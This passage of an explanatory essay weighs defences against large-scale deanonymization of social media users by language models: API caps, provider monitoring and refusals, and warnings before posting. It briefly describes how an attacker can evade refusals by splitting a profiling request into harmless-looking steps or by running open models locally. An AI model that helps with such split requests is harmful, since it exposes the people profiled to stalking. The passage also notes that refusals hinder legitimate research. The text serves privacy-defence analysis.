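Platforms can make posts harder to collect. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* suggests limiting how much data each API user can request, detecting automated scraping and restricting bulk exports.

Such limits hinder mass profiling but hardly affect someone with a single target. Under X's cap of 3 million post reads a month, a developer who needs 450 posts per person can profile about 6,700 people a month, while a stalker needs only 450 reads in total. The cap restricts researchers who study whole populations much more than the stalker, because they need far more data. It can also slow work on defences. Emmery's group collected the tweets for training its obfuscation program in less than a day, when access was cheap.

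Model providers can monitor requests and train their models to refuse to profile people. A request to guess a named user's age is easy to recognise, but an attacker can split the work into steps that look harmless, such as summarising some comments and then comparing two summaries. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) also points out that powerful models, including open ones, have become much cheaper and easier to obtain. Providers cannot monitor models that run on an attacker's own computer.

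Refusals also hinder research, as they did in the 2026 audit of social media recommenders. Exempting verified researchers would help, but providers would have to decide who qualifies. Monitoring also requires providers to examine what their users type, including users who aren't profiling anyone.

A platform could instead warn users before they post. Staab and colleagues suggest telling the user who wrote the shark comment that it might reveal a location, and offering a less revealing version. Wang and colleagues also recommend tools that highlight the revealing detail and let the user decide what to do. Their participants often edited the wrong words, so highlighting might help even people who are willing to make the effort. However, the platform would have to run the same inference on every draft, including those the user decides not to post.
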